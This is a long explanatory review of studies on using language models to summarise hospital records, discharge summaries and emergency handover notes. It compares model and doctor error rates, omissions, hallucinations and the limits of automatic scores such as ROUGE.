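Doctors write notes in date order, but Adams and colleagues found that they mostly organise their summaries of the hospital course by problem. To describe what happened with the apixaban, a summariser has to take one line from each of several notes and put them in sequence. The date on a note is only a partial guide, because a sentence copied from an earlier note may no longer be true. For example, "Apixaban on hold" was correct on 3 and 5 March but wrong on 7 March.

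To report the man's current treatment correctly, a model has to distinguish the pharmacist's note of 6 March, which recorded the restart, from the ward doctor's note the next day, which only repeated an old line. A model that uses the latest note will wrongly report that he is off his blood thinner. A model that uses the most frequent statement will make the same error, because "hold" appears three times and the restart once. A careful doctor would confirm the restart against the drug chart, but the model may not receive the chart.

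*Large Language Models with Temporal Reasoning for Longitudinal Clinical Summarization and Prediction* (Kruse, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested five small open models on intensive care stays longer than three days. The largest, a version of DeepSeek-R1, had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the others had 7 to 13 billion. In one test, the models wrote discharge summaries from tables of vital signs, laboratory results and treatments that were either in date order or shuffled. The models scored slightly better with the shuffled tables.

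Kruse and colleagues suggest that little was changing by then, since the tables covered only the last day or two before discharge. The scoring may also explain the result, because it measured how closely the words and meaning matched the doctor's summary. Adams and colleagues had already shown that such scores depend little on organisation. They built summaries from real sentences in the notes, ordering the sentences either to follow the doctor's summary or by date. The two versions scored 0.52 and 0.48 on one measure of word overlap and tied on another. On a separate test of coherence, where 0.5 is chance, the first version scored 0.75 and the second 0.54. The shuffling result is therefore weak evidence about whether those models could follow a sequence of events.

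The doctor's review in the same study is more informative, though very small. A senior emergency physician read ten pairs of summaries by Qwen2.5-7B, one of the five models. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Zero-Shot Large Language Models for Long Clinical Text Summarization with Temporal Reasoning* (Kruse, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the model had trouble with diagnoses that doctors proposed early and later disproved, and kept treating them as valid, which is the "possible heart attack" error. It also tended to present less relevant diagnoses as the main reason for admission. Models of that size are far weaker than those hospitals can use in December 2026, so the review shows what kind of mistake to look for but gives little evidence of how often current models make it.

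### Uncertainty, links and gaps

Shortening a text tends to remove its qualifications. A model could shorten "No growth at 36 hours, final report to follow" to "blood cultures negative". That is wrong on 7 March, even if it turns out to be right a few days later, because some bacteria take longer to grow. A premature "negative" is also worse than leaving the cultures out, since the family doctor would take it to mean that no result is pending.

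Some of the most useful statements in a summary don't appear in any single note. The endoscopist found an ulcer, the daughter mentioned ibuprofen and the laboratory measured the creatinine, but nobody wrote that the ibuprofen might explain both the ulcer and the kidney problem. A doctor has to put those facts together. If a model lists them separately, the reader may miss the connection, but if it writes "ulcer due to ibuprofen", it states a cause that no doctor recorded. The correct draft puts the conflicting accounts of ibuprofen next to the ulcer and the creatinine result, and leaves the conclusion to the doctor.

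Recent models are still much worse at connecting facts than at finding single ones. For *ClinTraceBench*, Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) turned the hospital records of 385 patients into long patient–clinician dialogues and tested four models on 6,271 questions about them: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results below are for models given the full dialogue covering all of a patient's visits.

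| Task | Correct answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Recall a treatment | 87–97% |
| Look up a laboratory value on a given date | 78–84% |
| Decline to answer when the record does not contain the answer | 70–91% |
| Classify how a value changed over several visits | 26–47% |
| List the earlier findings that support a later diagnosis | 19–28% |

The last figure is based on only 53 questions, and an answer counted as correct only if the list matched exactly, so the figure may exaggerate the weakness. The result for trends is more reliable because it is based on 889 questions. GPT-4o-mini classified trends correctly 26% of the time with the full history and 33% of the time with no history.

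Wang and colleagues also tested what information survives when a model answers questions from a summary. They inserted sentences in which a physician linked a finding to a diagnosis, then had a model condense each history to at most 500 tokens. Other models answered questions from that summary, or from one of two automatic systems for storing facts about a patient. These models recovered at most 5.3% of the inserted links. The test was harsh because the summary was very short and not written for a particular reader, but doubling its length did not restore accuracy on questions that spanned several visits.

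Noticing a gap is a different problem because the evidence is something missing from the notes. The man in the example has an ulcer and has gone back on a blood thinner. Doctors would normally give such a patient a drug to reduce stomach acid, but none of the notes mentions one. Either somebody forgot to prescribe it or somebody forgot to write it down, and a summariser can raise the question only by comparing the notes with what would normally be expected. The same applies to the unassigned cultures. Even if the notes supported every sentence of a summary and it left out nothing important in them, the man could still go home without the medicine.

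In Wang and colleagues' test, a longer history made models worse at recognising that information was missing. Given only the most recent visit, the four models declined to answer 88% to 99% of the questions that had no answer in the record. Given the full history, each declined less often. A long record probably contains more material that looks like an answer.

### One consultation compared with a whole stay

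A study of single consultations gives much lower error rates, which people often quote for clinical summaries in general. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, who were developing a product that writes clinical notes from transcripts of doctor's appointments, reported the study in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025). They had a June 2023 version of GPT-4 write notes from 25 transcripts of primary care consultations under 18 different set-ups, which gave 450 notes. Fifty doctors reviewed the notes. Two of them checked each sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

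| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with the error | 191 | 1,712 |
| Out of | 12,999 sentences in the notes | 49,590 sentences in the transcripts |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Errors that could change diagnosis or treatment | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |

The two rates understate how much more common omissions were, because they have different denominators. Per note, there were about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions. Asgari and colleagues stress that an individual hallucination was more likely to be serious than an individual omission, but there were still more than three times as many serious omissions as serious hallucinations.

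A rate of 1.47% per sentence sounds small, but a summary has many sentences. If each sentence had a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, the chance that a summary of 30 sentences contained at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

The notes in the study averaged 29 sentences, so this is a realistic length. The assumption that errors are independent is much less realistic, because one misreading can produce several false sentences. If a model misreads the example record as showing that the man had a heart attack, the summary may list the diagnosis, describe the treatment and include a request for a cardiology appointment. Clustered errors affect fewer summaries but do more damage to each one. If hallucinations always came in groups of three, the same average rate would affect about 15% of summaries instead of 36%.

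The hallucination rate also varied widely with the set-up. In one experiment, GPT-4 broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from them. The 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations. In another experiment, with more detailed instructions and a fixed output format, there were 3. Assuming notes of average length and independent errors, the chance of at least one hallucination in 30 sentences would be about 90% with the first set-up and 12% with the second. The overall rate of 1.47% is an average over 18 designs, good and bad, and a hospital's own rate would depend on which design it used.

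None of these numbers applies to a hospital stay. A consultation transcript records one conversation on one day. It contains few copied passages and no later results, and if the patient corrects something, the correction usually comes soon after the mistake. The transcripts had about four sentences for every sentence of the note, whereas the Columbia records had about 60 for every sentence of the hospital course. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates, and Asgari and colleagues' result is the lowest in that range.

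### What a larger context window solves

A larger context window solves the problem of volume for most hospital stays. The average Columbia stay was 11,839 tokens, too long for the 8,192-token tool in San Diego but about 3% of a 400,000-token window. Tests show that longer records reduce accuracy only slightly until they exceed the window, at which point accuracy collapses. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B answered 96.4% of questions correctly on the shortest quarter of records and 93.8% on the longest. Llama-Poro-2-70B, whose window was too small for the longest records, fell from 92.6% to 6.2%.

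The 1,233-note stay that Landes and colleagues mention would probably fit in a context window of 2 million tokens, although they maintain that such a window is too small for the longest admissions. At the Columbia average of about 630 tokens per note, the stay would come to roughly 780,000 tokens. However, a chart summary may need a lifetime of records, which could exceed the window.

The other difficulties remain even when a model can read all the notes at once. The ten extracts in the example amount to a few hundred tokens, which every model in these studies could read together, but the model would still face the outdated lines, the conflicting accounts of ibuprofen and the missing stomach medicine. A larger context window can even add to the problem, because it lets in more copies of the old statements.

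Kruse and colleagues' results fit this. They also had models draft the assessment and plan for each day of a stay, using that day's data alone, with the previous day's note, or with all previous notes. For Qwen2.5-7B, whose 128,000-token window left plenty of room, word overlap with the doctor's own note rose from 15.2 to 20.7 when the previous day's note was added, but only to 21.6 with all previous notes. Part of the first increase probably reflects copying, since doctors reuse the previous day's text and a model that does the same will score well.

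*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, September 2026) is the most demanding recent test. It contains 508 questions that a doctor might have when admitting a patient, such as what happened in earlier episodes of pancreatitis. The 68 patients sampled at Stanford had a median of 400 earlier notes, and one had 9,319. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the questions and reference answers from the notes, and physicians checked them. The main measure was the share of the reference answer's facts that a model's reply included.

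With the most recent notes filling its context window, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 78%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 73% and GPT 5.4 at 72%. For these models on this task, omission was a much bigger problem than hallucination. In a sample of 50 questions, the record supported 99.2% of the facts in their answers.

Models recovered a 12 percentage point smaller share of the facts when the answer required notes from several encounters than when one source was enough. They recovered 67% of the facts for questions about how a disease had progressed and 76% for questions about imaging. In one case, a model confused separate admissions for urinary infections and missed the culture report, which named the bacterium and the antibiotics that would work against it. In another, a model contradicted itself about whether a bone marrow biopsy existed. The relevant notes were in the context window both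 times. Cahoon and colleagues attribute the failures to duplicated text and unclear dates.

The usual alternative to a large window is retrieval, in which software searches the record for the passages most relevant to a question and gives only those to the model. The best retrieval method in the Stanford test searched by meaning instead of exact words. It matched or beat the full window while using 69% fewer tokens on average, and it found the culture report and the biopsy. It also performed better with very old evidence. Kruse and colleagues' reviewer also saw slightly fewer hallucinations with retrieval, although the inputs for those summaries were already short, averaging under 2,000 tokens.

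Retrieval did not help models combine evidence. They still scored 13 percentage points lower on questions that needed several encounters with the best search method, and 20 points lower when the model ran its own searches step by step. Searching by similarity also can't show which information is current. *MedBeads* (2026) points out that a diagnosis doctors have withdrawn can still match a query closely. In the example, a search for "heart attack" would return four notes that suspect one but might miss the note that rules it out.

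The Stanford scores may be too low because many questions had more than one reasonable answer. When Cahoon and colleagues credited models for the best match among several approved answers, the share of facts recovered rose by an average of 12 percentage points, though models still left facts out. The scores may also overstate how well models would summarise records, because each question told the model what to look for. A discharge summary has to mention the blood cultures to a family doctor who doesn't know that anyone took them and so wouldn't ask.

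## Emergency department handover notes at Weill Cornell and UCSF

An emergency visit usually lasts hours, so it produces fewer notes to summarise than a week on a ward. However, when an emergency doctor hands a patient to a ward, test results are often still outstanding and the plan may change within the hour. Researchers tested models on emergency visits early, so the results come from models that are now old (Llama 2 and GPT-4 from 2023, and GPT-4o from 2024).

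The system tested at NewYork-Presbyterian/Weill Cornell, an 840-bed hospital in New York, wrote handover notes for patients going to a ward. Two studies at UCSF covered the related tasks of writing summaries for emergency patients who went home and one-sentence introductions to patients for the emergency doctor.

### How the Weill Cornell system built a note

Hartman and colleagues used the records of 1,500 emergency patients to train the system and another 100 to test it. The hospital admitted all 1,600 patients between April and September 2023. The software built each handover note in four steps. The last column below is inferred from the design, since the study did not measure the losses at each step.

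| Step | What the software did | What the step can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Copying by rule | Copied laboratory results, vital signs, medicines, requests for specialists and radiologists' conclusions into fixed fields. Some tests, such as drug levels and the pregnancy hormone hCG, appeared only if abnormal. | A normal result. If the field is blank, the ward doctor can't tell a negative pregnancy test from one that nobody ordered. |
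| Filtering the notes | Ranked notes by type and time, and looked for duplicate sentences. | A late change of plan, because progress notes ranked below the main emergency note and the specialists' notes. |
| Choosing sentences | A small language model, RoBERTa, picked the sentences most likely to contribute to a handover note. | A sentence that corrects another one, such as "heparin stopped" after "heparin started". |
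| Writing | Llama 2 wrote the history, possible diagnoses, immediate plan, events in the department and destination. | The order of events, the link between two facts, or the doctor's uncertainty. |

The second and third steps were necessary because Llama 2 had a context window of only 4,096 tokens. A current model would not need those steps, but its larger window would not restore the normal results that the copying rules left out.

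The team used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which was small even in 2023. Patient data had to stay on the hospital's own computers, which had only 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Hartman told the journalist Greg Freeman that the hospital's data security restrictions had kept the team from using the most advanced models.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, continuing its training on handover notes that the hospital's doctors had already written. Because the notes varied in quality, Hartman and three senior emergency physicians first spent 200 hours correcting and annotating them. A hospital whose doctors don't write such notes would have no comparable training data.

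### Higher automatic scores, lower ratings from doctors

The three physicians then each read the emergency records of 50 test patients and rated two notes per patient, the doctor's original and the model's, which gave 150 ratings of each kind. The researchers also scored the notes with automatic measures, which ranked the two kinds of note in the opposite order from the physicians' ratings.

| Measure | Model's notes | Doctors' notes |
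|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (0 to 1) | 0.494 | 0.251 |
| ROUGE-2 (0 to 1) | 0.322 | 0.088 |
| ROUGE-L (0 to 1) | 0.391 | 0.154 |
| SCALE, an estimate of how well the source notes support the text | 0.691 | 0.456 |
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Completeness (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Readability (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 4.64 |
| Correctness (1 to 5) | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Overall safety (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 4.50 |

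*ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of measures that compare a machine's summary with one or more summaries written by people, called references. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L looks for the longest run of words that appears in the same order in both, allowing other words in between. In its simplest form, ROUGE-2 is

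word pairs that appear in both texts ÷ word pairs in the reference.

Suppose the reference says "hold apixaban until endoscopy tomorrow morning", which has five pairs of adjacent words. The draft "continue apixaban until endoscopy tomorrow morning" shares four of them and scores 0.8, although a ward that followed it would give a blood thinner to a patient who may be bleeding. The draft "no blood thinner before the scope" gives the right instruction but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

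A mistake like writing "continue" instead of "hold" changes one word, so it barely affects the score of a whole note. In *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) reviewed measures for evaluating medical summaries and concluded that the older automatic ones frequently miss hallucinations, don't assess the quality of reasoning and struggle to judge relevance.

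The choice of reference gave the model a further advantage at Weill Cornell. Hartman and colleagues calculated ROUGE against notes they had corrected themselves, and they had trained the model on 1,500 notes corrected in the same way. The model had therefore learned the style of the reference, while the emergency doctors had written their notes before anyone corrected them. The doctors' ROUGE-2 score of 0.088 probably reflects how heavily the team rewrote the notes more than how good the originals were. The model met all three thresholds that Hartman and colleagues cite for a long summary that is close to its reference (0.4 for ROUGE-1, 0.2 for ROUGE-2 and 0.3 for ROUGE-L), while the doctors met none of them.

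SCALE, which compares each summary with the source notes rather than the corrected notes, also gave the model's summaries higher scores. Hartman and colleagues explain that such measures penalise doctors for writing concisely, with shortcuts and jargon. Doctors also include things they know about the patient that are not in the record, which lowers their scores when the comparison is automatic. The physicians who read the record rated the doctors' notes as more correct.

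### Incompleteness and faulty logic

Most of the model's notes were usable as drafts. The physicians had agreed beforehand that a usefulness rating of 3 was good enough for a note that a doctor would edit. The model's notes met that standard in 92% of ratings, compared with 97% for the doctors' notes.

The reviewers rated safety on the assumption that nobody would edit the notes. They gave neither kind of note a rating of 1, the level for a life-threatening risk. Of the model's 150 safety ratings for incompleteness, 13 (8.7%) were at level 2, the second worst. For faulty logic, 11 (7.3%) were at that level. The doctors' notes received no level 2 ratings for either problem. The reviewers identified a risk from hallucinations in only 5 of the 150 ratings, all at level 4, next to no risk.

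These are percentages of ratings, and the share of notes with a serious problem could be higher. Three physicians rated each note, so the 13 ratings for completeness came from at least 5 and at most 13 notes, or 10% to 26% of the 50. The article also gives a "rate of incorrectness" of 9.6% for the model and 2.0% for the doctors. Those figures match how far the average correctness ratings fell below a perfect 5, so they are probably not the share of notes with an error. The model's notes scored below 5 for correctness in 35% of ratings, and the doctors' notes in 9%.

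Hartman is chief executive and co-founder of Abstractive Health, which develops software of this kind. *Automating and Evaluating LLM-Generated ED Handoff Notes*, a conference abstract by Hartman, Campion and colleagues about the same system, lists two more of the researchers as company staff. The three reviewing physicians worked for the hospital, but they had also designed the copying rules and helped correct the training notes. Both connections would tend to favour the model, which makes its lower ratings more believable but is more of a concern for the reassuring findings, such as the absence of any life-threatening error in 50 notes.

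### Emergency summaries at UCSF

Williams and colleagues gave their models the easier task of summarising a single note by the emergency clinician for each of 100 randomly chosen visits between 2012 and 2023. They used the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo. The notes were typically about 800 words long, and GPT-4 reduced them to about 235. Two trainee emergency doctors checked each summary, and a senior doctor settled any disagreements.

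| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo | Where GPT-4's errors were most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with no error | 33% | 10% | – |
| With an inaccuracy | 10% | 36% | The plan |
| With a hallucination | 42% | 64% | The plan, and other events during the visit |
| With an omission | 47% | 50% | Examination findings, then the history of the current complaint |

GPT-4 produced far fewer inaccuracies than the older model but left out relevant information almost as often. The omissions included a patient's known blood clot in the lung, a concern about a paracetamol overdose and a report of a suspicious injury. A doctor checking for false statements will focus on the plan, but the omissions were mainly in the examination and history.

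The reviewers described 48 hallucinations by GPT-4 in their comments. In 15 of them, the model filled in words that UCSF had removed from the notes to protect patients' identities. Another 24 were invented follow-up arrangements or advice, such as appointments with rheumatology and neurology that the note never mentioned. When Williams and colleagues disregarded these kinds of error, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%.

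Setting aside the filled-in words is reasonable because a hospital's own system would read the complete note. Setting aside the follow-up is harder to justify. Advice to return if a fever develops may be sensible even if nobody recorded giving it, but a family doctor who reads that a neurologist will see the patient may not make a referral.

The type of patient may partly explain why hallucinations were so common at UCSF and so minor at Weill Cornell. The UCSF patients were going home, and discharge summaries normally end with follow-up advice, which a model may add even when the note contains none. The Weill Cornell patients were moving to a ward and didn't need outpatient appointments yet. The counting also differed. UCSF's reviewers recorded every unsupported statement, whereas Weill Cornell's safety ratings would not show a hallucination that carried no risk.

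A senior emergency doctor rated the potential harm of GPT-4's errors at 0.57 on average, on the scale from 0 to 7. Inaccuracies averaged 0.70, omissions 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42. Out of about 120 errors, only three scored 4 or more, the levels for permanent harm:

- The model replaced a removed diagnosis with "vertigo, likely due to a stroke" when the patient had a migraine. This scored 6.
- A summary left out that staff had activated the emergency response for a suspected stroke. This scored 4.
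- A summary left out the measured pressure in a patient's eye, which also scored 4.

The worst of the three errors resulted from redactions in the research data, and the other two were omissions. The low average can't be extended to handover notes, because Williams and colleagues excluded every patient admitted to the hospital. Admitted patients are sicker, and only they need a handover to a ward.

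### One-sentence summaries from earlier records

Emergency doctors usually begin a note with a "one-liner", a sentence giving the patient's age, relevant history and reason for coming. It influences what the next reader thinks is wrong with the patient. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could write the one-liner from a patient's earlier hospital notes.

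For each patient, the researchers took the latest note of each type, up to seven, from the most recent hospital admission before the emergency visit. A patient's notes together averaged about 5,600 words. GPT-4o first selected the notes needed for the patient's complaint, usually three or four, and then wrote a one-sentence summary, or one-liner. Its instructions included three similar cases with one-liners by doctors. Twenty-one emergency physicians compared the model's one-liner with the original doctor's in 99 cases, without knowing which was which.

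| | GPT-4o | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (1 to 5) | 4.18 | 3.40 |
| Completeness (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 3.25 |
| Usefulness for clinical decisions (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.21 |
| Cases in which the reviewer preferred it | 50 | 38 |

The reviewers had no preference in the other 11 cases. Excluding those, they preferred the model's sentence 57% of the time, with a margin of error from 46% to 67%, so the preference could be due to chance. The differences in the ratings are too large to be due to chance, but the comparison was unequal. The original doctors had met the patient, while the reviewers saw only the old notes, so anything a doctor had learned at the bedside could look like an invention. This would affect the accuracy ratings most, and they show the largest gap. Golchini and colleagues removed 12 cases in which the doctor's sentence gave a different complaint from the one the model had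 received, and they describe the remaining differences as likely upper limits on the model's advantage. Only one reviewer rated each case.

The result is still more favourable to the model than the one at Weill Cornell. GPT-4o is a much stronger model than Llama 2, and a single sentence about the past leaves less room for error than a note that also describes the present and includes a plan. Even so, the first version of the system, without example cases, often confused past and present. It presented long-standing conditions as new complaints and attached old test results to the current visit. Adding examples made these errors much less common but did not eliminate them.

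In one case, both the model and the doctor wrote that the patient had a clot in a vein in the brain. An earlier team had suspected one, but the final scan had not confirmed it. The doctor had entered the mistake in the emergency record before any model was involved.

### When the plan is still changing

The facts in a handover note can go out of date while someone is writing it, unlike those in a discharge summary, which describes a stay that is over. Two of GPT-4's inaccuracies at UCSF came from reporting an interim plan as final. The emergency notes contained both the interim plan, written when one doctor handed over to another, and a later final plan. One summary included instructions to follow up laboratory results and the psychiatrists' recommendations, although the final decision was that the patient was safe to go home. Another summary listed paracetamol as given when a doctor had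 prescribed it but nobody had given it.

Both kinds of error would matter more on a ward. A doctor who believes a patient has already had the first dose of an antibiotic may not order another for hours. The emergency note alone may not confirm whether the patient received the first dose, because a nurse records it elsewhere.

The Weill Cornell test could not fully examine this problem because the physicians reviewed the records months later. They could judge whether a note matched the record more easily than whether it had been true when the patient moved. In live use, the software would also have to draft the note at that moment, possibly before the emergency doctor or a specialist had finished writing.

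*Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (2025) tested summaries under more realistic conditions. Between February and April 2024, emergency clinicians at NYU Langone rated GPT-4 summaries of 50 patients, organised under the I-PASS headings, while still on shift. The median rating for quality and usefulness was 4 out of 5, and the clinicians raised safety concerns in 6% of cases. In their comments, they reported missing medicines, laboratory results or other essential details six times, and disagreed with the model's description of the patient's stability, vital signs or tests eight times. The sample is small, but disagreements about stability matter because a ward doctor needs to know it first, and it depends on a judgement that may not be in the notes yet.

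*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) proposes drafting handovers by comparing what the computer has logged with what a person reports, whereas most such systems summarise a single record. The method tracks where each fact came from and measures the result against the true state of the task. In an emergency department, it would check the doctor's statement that the patient has had antibiotics against the nurse's record of the dose. The ward would then see any disagreement, which a fluent summary of either source would hide.

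Hartman told Freeman that emergency doctors across the United States generally hand over by telephone or in person and often write no handover note, so the usual alternative to a drafted note also differs from the one in these tests. A draft could give the ward a written list of results and medicines that it would not otherwise have. But if the draft replaced the conversation, the ward doctor would lose the chance to ask what had changed in the last half hour.

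Emergency clinicians did the rating at Weill Cornell and NYU Langone, so both sets of scores reflect the views of people who send handover notes. The NYU Langone researchers recommend asking the recipients as well. A vague plan may be much less useful to a ward doctor who has never seen the patient than to the emergency doctor who already knows what it means.

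## Blind comparisons with doctors' discharge summaries

In a blind comparison, reviewers rate summaries without knowing whether a doctor or a model wrote them, so they can't mark one down because software produced it. Researchers at three hospital groups have tested models on discharge summaries this way, with different results. At UCSF, the model's summaries contained more errors than the doctors'. At an academic hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, the two kinds of summary had the same total score, but reviewers trusted the doctors' more often. In London, reviewers judged about 92% of the model's summaries fit to sign with minor edits or none, compared with 70% of the doctors'.

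### How the three studies worked

Williams and colleagues randomly chose 100 stays from UCSF's general medical service. Mehri and colleagues studied patients who left the Groningen hospital during one week in April 2025. The London study, *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, 2026), covers the five hospitals of Imperial College Healthcare and appeared in JAMA Network Open. Imperial College London's web page about the results credits JMIR AI instead, but that journal published the earlier development paper by Carenzo and colleagues. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports more of the study's figures, including the length of stay.

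| | UCSF | Groningen | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o, inside Epic's hospital-course tool | GPT-4o mini |
| Summaries | 100 pairs, each covering one stay | 292 pairs, each covering one stay | 645 by the model and 649 by doctors, covering different stays |
| Dates of the stays | 2019–2022 | Discharges of 14–20 April 2025 | September 2022 to September 2023 |
| What the model read | All notes except discharge documents | Selected types of note, the problem list, coded events and basic patient details | Information from the electronic record |
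| Length of stay | 3–6 days | Not reported | Median 3.0 days |
| Reviewers | 22 fully trained doctors: 14 from hospitals, 3 family doctors and 5 from nursing facilities | 8 clinicians, half of them junior | 12 doctors who routinely write discharge summaries |
| Did reviewers have the record? | The hospital doctors did | No | Yes |
| Main measures | Quality (1 to 5), number of errors, potential harm (0 to 7) | Completeness, correctness and conciseness (1 to 5 each), trust | Whether the reviewer would sign the summary |

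The UCSF sample came from a narrow group of patients. The researchers excluded the longest records and anyone who died or moved between specialties. Of 145,501 stays on the general medical service, 6,189 (about 4%) met the criteria.

In Groningen, 1,065 patients left the hospital that week, but only 300 had a finished letter from a doctor. Mehri and colleagues could not check whether those 300 resembled the rest. Doctors may finish letters sooner after simple stays, which would make the sample easier than the hospital's usual cases. The software failed to produce a summary for six of the 300 patients, and the researchers left them out, so the scores cover only the summaries it produced.

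The blinding was imperfect. The UCSF doctors used more abbreviations than the model, and their narratives had more gaps where the hospital had removed identifying details. In earlier work by the Groningen group, clinicians correctly identified most of the model's summaries. Reviewers who guess whether a doctor or a model wrote a summary may rate it higher or lower because of their opinion of AI.

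### Errors and omissions at UCSF

The UCSF study checked for errors most thoroughly. For each stay, two hospital doctors separately read all the notes and listed the errors in both narratives, and a third doctor merged their lists. The reviewers had first practised on two other stays, and eight of the 14 did poorly enough to need retraining, which suggests that even experienced doctors don't find it easy to identify and classify errors in a summary.

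| | Model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per narrative | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| – omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| – inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| – hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Average potential harm of an error (0 to 7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Potential harm of the whole narrative (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Conciseness (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
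| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |

Omissions account for about four fifths of the gap in errors between the model and the doctors. The difference in hallucinations, or unsupported additions, was small and could be due to chance. Some of the doctors' "hallucinations" may have been true, because doctors sometimes include things they know about a patient that are not in the notes.

The model's extra errors were mostly mild. Six of the model's errors and five of the doctors' scored 4 or more for potential harm, the range for permanent harm. Ten of those 11 errors were omissions. The model's errors were no more dangerous on average than the doctors', but its narratives contained more of them, which may be why reviewers rated the narratives' overall potential for harm more than twice as high.

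Both overall averages are below 1, the level for emotional distress or inconvenience. However, one of the model's 100 narratives scored 4 or more overall, and none of the doctors' did. With only one such case, the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 5%.

The difference in overall quality could also be due to chance, and reviewers showed no clear preference between the two versions. The eight reviewers from family practice and nursing facilities, who normally receive discharge summaries, found the model's narratives more concise but, like the hospital doctors, less comprehensive.

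### Brevity and trust in Groningen

Mehri and colleagues also found that the model's summaries were less complete but more concise than the doctors'. The model's median score was 4.5 for completeness and 5.0 for conciseness, while the doctors scored 5.0 and 4.5. Both had a median of 5.0 for correctness and a total of 14 out of 15. With so many scores near the maximum, the scale could not distinguish good summaries from excellent ones.

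The equal totals are only partly reassuring, because adding the scores gives half a point of conciseness the same weight as half a point of completeness. Completeness matters more to a patient, since nobody may follow up a test result that the summary leaves out, whereas extra words take the next doctor a few minutes to read.

The reviewers also answered a yes-or-no question about whether they would trust each summary for routine clinical use, and here the doctors did better.

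| | Model's summaries | Doctors' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers trusted it | 249 (85.3%) | 279 (95.5%) |
| One of the two trusted it | 34 (11.6%) | 13 (4.5%) |
| Neither trusted it | 9 (3.1%) | 0 |

Mehri and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have recognised the model's style and therefore trusted its summaries less. That could explain some of the difference, but the model's summaries also left out content. Twenty of them (6.8%) scored 2 or less for completeness. Of these, ten omitted the clinical course and nine the management plan. Five omitted medicines and four the medical history, although other parts of a full discharge letter might have supplied these details.

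The model's summaries also varied much less in length than the doctors'. They averaged 124 words and ranged from 68 to 176, while the doctors' averaged 204 and ranged from 40 to 966. The software's limit of 4,096 output tokens was too high to explain this. Epic prompted the model to concentrate on clinically relevant information and leave out routine details, and the resulting summaries were about as long for complicated stays as for simple ones.

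### Fitness to sign and potential harm in London

In the London study, the reviewer decided whether each summary was suitable for sign-off. The researchers aimed only to show that the model's summaries were not appreciably worse than the doctors', but the model did much better.

| | Model's summaries | Doctors' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to sign with minor edits or none | 92% | 70% |
| Scored 3 or more for potential harm from missing or incorrect information | 26.2% | 45.1% |
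| Scored 3 or more for potential harm in the plan and requested actions | 26.8% | 51.5% |

With about 650 summaries in each group, chance would explain only about four percentage points of the 22-point gap in sign-off. According to Yesil, the model also led by 19 to 29 points on accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone.

A summary that was fit to sign could still be dangerous. If 92% of the model's summaries were fit to sign and 26.2% had a high harm score, at least 18% must have been both. The same calculation gives at least 15% for the doctors' summaries. Reviewers presumably thought that a small correction, such as adding a missing scan, would remove the danger. This protects the patient only if the signing doctor notices the problem and corrects it. Imperial College London also reports that the model's summaries sometimes contained incorrect information, and the team intends the tool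 to produce drafts for a clinician to check.

The doctors' summaries in the study were the originals from the patients' records. Reviewers would have wanted more than minor changes to about 195 of the 649 before signing them, but doctors had presumably already sent most of these to family practices.

### How the London team built its template

In the development study, Carenzo and colleagues worked on the prompt for the London study with the doctors who write discharge summaries there. They first watched resident doctors at work, noting which documents the doctors opened, in what order, and what they took from each. The team then wrote a prompt for two sections of the discharge summary, the "clinical summary" and the "plan and requested actions", following guidelines from the Royal College of Physicians and an NHS information standard.

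Four resident doctors and a group of data scientists revised the prompt over three rounds, using 43 hospital stays and keeping nine more for a final test. After the first round, each doctor chose the best case they had reviewed, and the team added these four cases to the prompt as examples for GPT-4 to imitate. The prompt also included an instruction to spell out abbreviations, because "PT" can mean physiotherapy, prothrombin time (a blood-clotting test) or "patient".

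The share of summaries that the doctors refused to sign fell from 47% in the first round to 18% in the second, but the evaluation form had also changed. In the first round, doctors could answer only "yes" or "no", and in the second they could also choose "yes, with minor changes". The share of plain "yes" answers barely changed, from 53% to 54%, so much of the apparent improvement may have come from the new option. In the final test, doctors would have signed three of the nine summaries unchanged and five with minor changes. The 92% in the later study combines the same two answers, so it does not show how many drafts needed no correction.

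The gain in readability is more convincing. Doctors rated 44% of summaries clear and concise in the first round and 79% in the second.

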